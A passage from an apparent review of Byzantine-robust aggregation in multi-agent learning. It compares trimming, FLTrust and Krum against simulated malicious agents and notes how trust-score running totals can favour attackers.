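Hairi and colleagues compared trimming with FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues that weights updates by their similarity to a reference and rescales them to the same length. Ten simulated agents, two of them malicious, learned to predict their rewards while moving at random in a task about covering landmarks without colliding. Trimming did best overall. Even under an attack designed against it, its prediction error was comparable to that of plain averaging without attackers. FLTrust's final error was 0.801 when the attackers sent random noise. Under an attack designed for Krum, FLTrust's error was low, but the honest agents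 did not agree with each other. With Krum, the agents agreed on poor predictions.

This comparison put FLTrust at a disadvantage because each agent used its own parameters as the reference instead of an update from a clean dataset. The comparison also tested false parameters rather than poisoned data, and it used a fixed policy, so the agents never learned how to act.

Some methods combine robust estimation with trust scores. FLTrust is one, because the rescaling limits each update's influence regardless of its score. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes an approach that scores participants by their agreement with the majority and gradually reduces the influence of suspicious participants. Huang and colleagues similarly keep a running total of each neighbour's distance from the median.

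However, such a total can favour the attackers if the honest numbers keep varying. In the seven-number example, the median is 11 when the attackers send 12, so the attackers are always 1 away from it, while the honest agents are 1.4 away on average. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the honest agents end up with the same value.
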